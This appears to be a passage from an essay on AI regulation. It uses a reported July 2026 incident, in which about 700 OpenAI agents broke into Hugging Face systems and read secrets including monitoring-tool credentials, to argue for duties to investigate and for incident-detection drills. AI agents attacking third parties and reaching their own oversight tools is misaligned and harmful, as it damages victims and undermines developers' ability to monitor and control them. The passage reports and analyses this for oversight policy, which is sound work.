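A company can keep every promise to report and still leave the principal uninformed if it doesn't know what its own systems have done. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the dates of that incident show how long a developer can remain unaware.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 | The attack begins, on Fortune's timeline |
| 11–13 | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
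| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it is affected |
| 19 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects that activity to the attack |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

Fortune (2026) got its dates from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in and OpenAI's own discoveries. The question on 16 July comes from *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). If a regulator had asked that day whether OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone, OpenAI could truthfully have said it knew of no such attack. Most of these dates rest on OpenAI's word, but a company hiding the attack would have had little reason to draw the victim's attention to itself.

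People also underestimated the size of the attack for weeks. Early accounts described one or two agents, but METR's review in late August found about 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

A company can be at fault even when it didn't know about a problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signs of trouble before the breach. Axios also says the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. A developer that relies on such a tool to learn what its agents are doing has to protect the tool from them.

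Further testing doesn't always show a developer how risky its models are. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. It strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because of this ambiguity. Nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence of high risk, despite a large randomised trial. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available.

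### What to do when neither side knows

If nobody can see the halfway point of the detector project, the funder's best choice is Green and Taylor's simple contract, with its single deadline. If nobody knows whether the project is any good, she can start with a small, informative milestone, such as the prototypes Wolf mentions in venture capital, and keep the right to stop.

No finished tool reveals a dangerous capability, and the first visible sign of one may be an accident. The regulator can't base her terms on what the company believes, so she has to base them on what it has done to find out. If the tests are inconclusive, she can require safeguards until someone shows that the risk is low. Anthropic voluntarily took roughly this approach in May 2025.

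A duty to report dangerous capabilities doesn't make a company look for them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. If it has one and nobody finds out, there is a 20% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. If the company finds the capability, it must accept restrictions that cost it $1 billion and prevent the accident. A thorough test costs $20 million and always finds the capability, while a quick one costs $5 million and finds it 30% of the time. The table gives the company's expected costs in millions of dollars.

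| | Test | Restrictions | Harm, if the company must pay for it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Quick test | 5 | 30 | 140 | 175 |
| Thorough test | 20 | 100 | 0 | 120 |

If the company only has to report what it knows, and doesn't have to pay for the harm, it does best not to look at all, because it can then be honest and still have nothing to report. If the law requires a test but doesn't say how good it must be, the company will choose the quick test, which costs $35 million instead of $120 million.

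If the company has to pay for the harm whether or not it knew of the danger, the thorough test becomes its cheapest choice, even without a duty to investigate. But this works only if the company can pay. If it could pay only $5 billion, not looking would cost it $100 million, the quick test $105 million and the thorough test still $120 million, so it would again prefer not to look. A duty to investigate is therefore most useful where the possible harm is more than the company could pay for.

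Such a duty is also easier to enforce than a duty to report, because a regulator has to prove only that the company didn't run a required test, not that it knew about a capability and hid it. The rules should specify the test, how much effort the company must put into it, and preferably who runs it. They should also require a company that answers "no" to say how it looked, so that the regulator can distinguish "we tested for this and found nothing" from "we haven't checked".

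Anthropic's policy promises "significant effort" to investigate the case for risk and to share the results, so it includes both duties in voluntary form. But for a risky model that it uses only internally, the company has 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that the model poses significant extra risks. If it never makes that determination, the 30 days never start. A regulator could start them at an event that doesn't depend on the company's judgement, such as the first day staff use the model.

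She could test how quickly the company notices incidents. An auditor might stage harmless escapes on dates that the company doesn't know, and the contract might require the company to report nine out of ten within 24 hours. In July, OpenAI took eight days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to notice suspicious activity in its own systems. Anthropic aims to keep complete records of its important development work and use AI to search them for problems, which should make such a target easier to meet. A company that failed the drills would have to improve its monitoring before it could run more capable agents, even if all its past reports were true.
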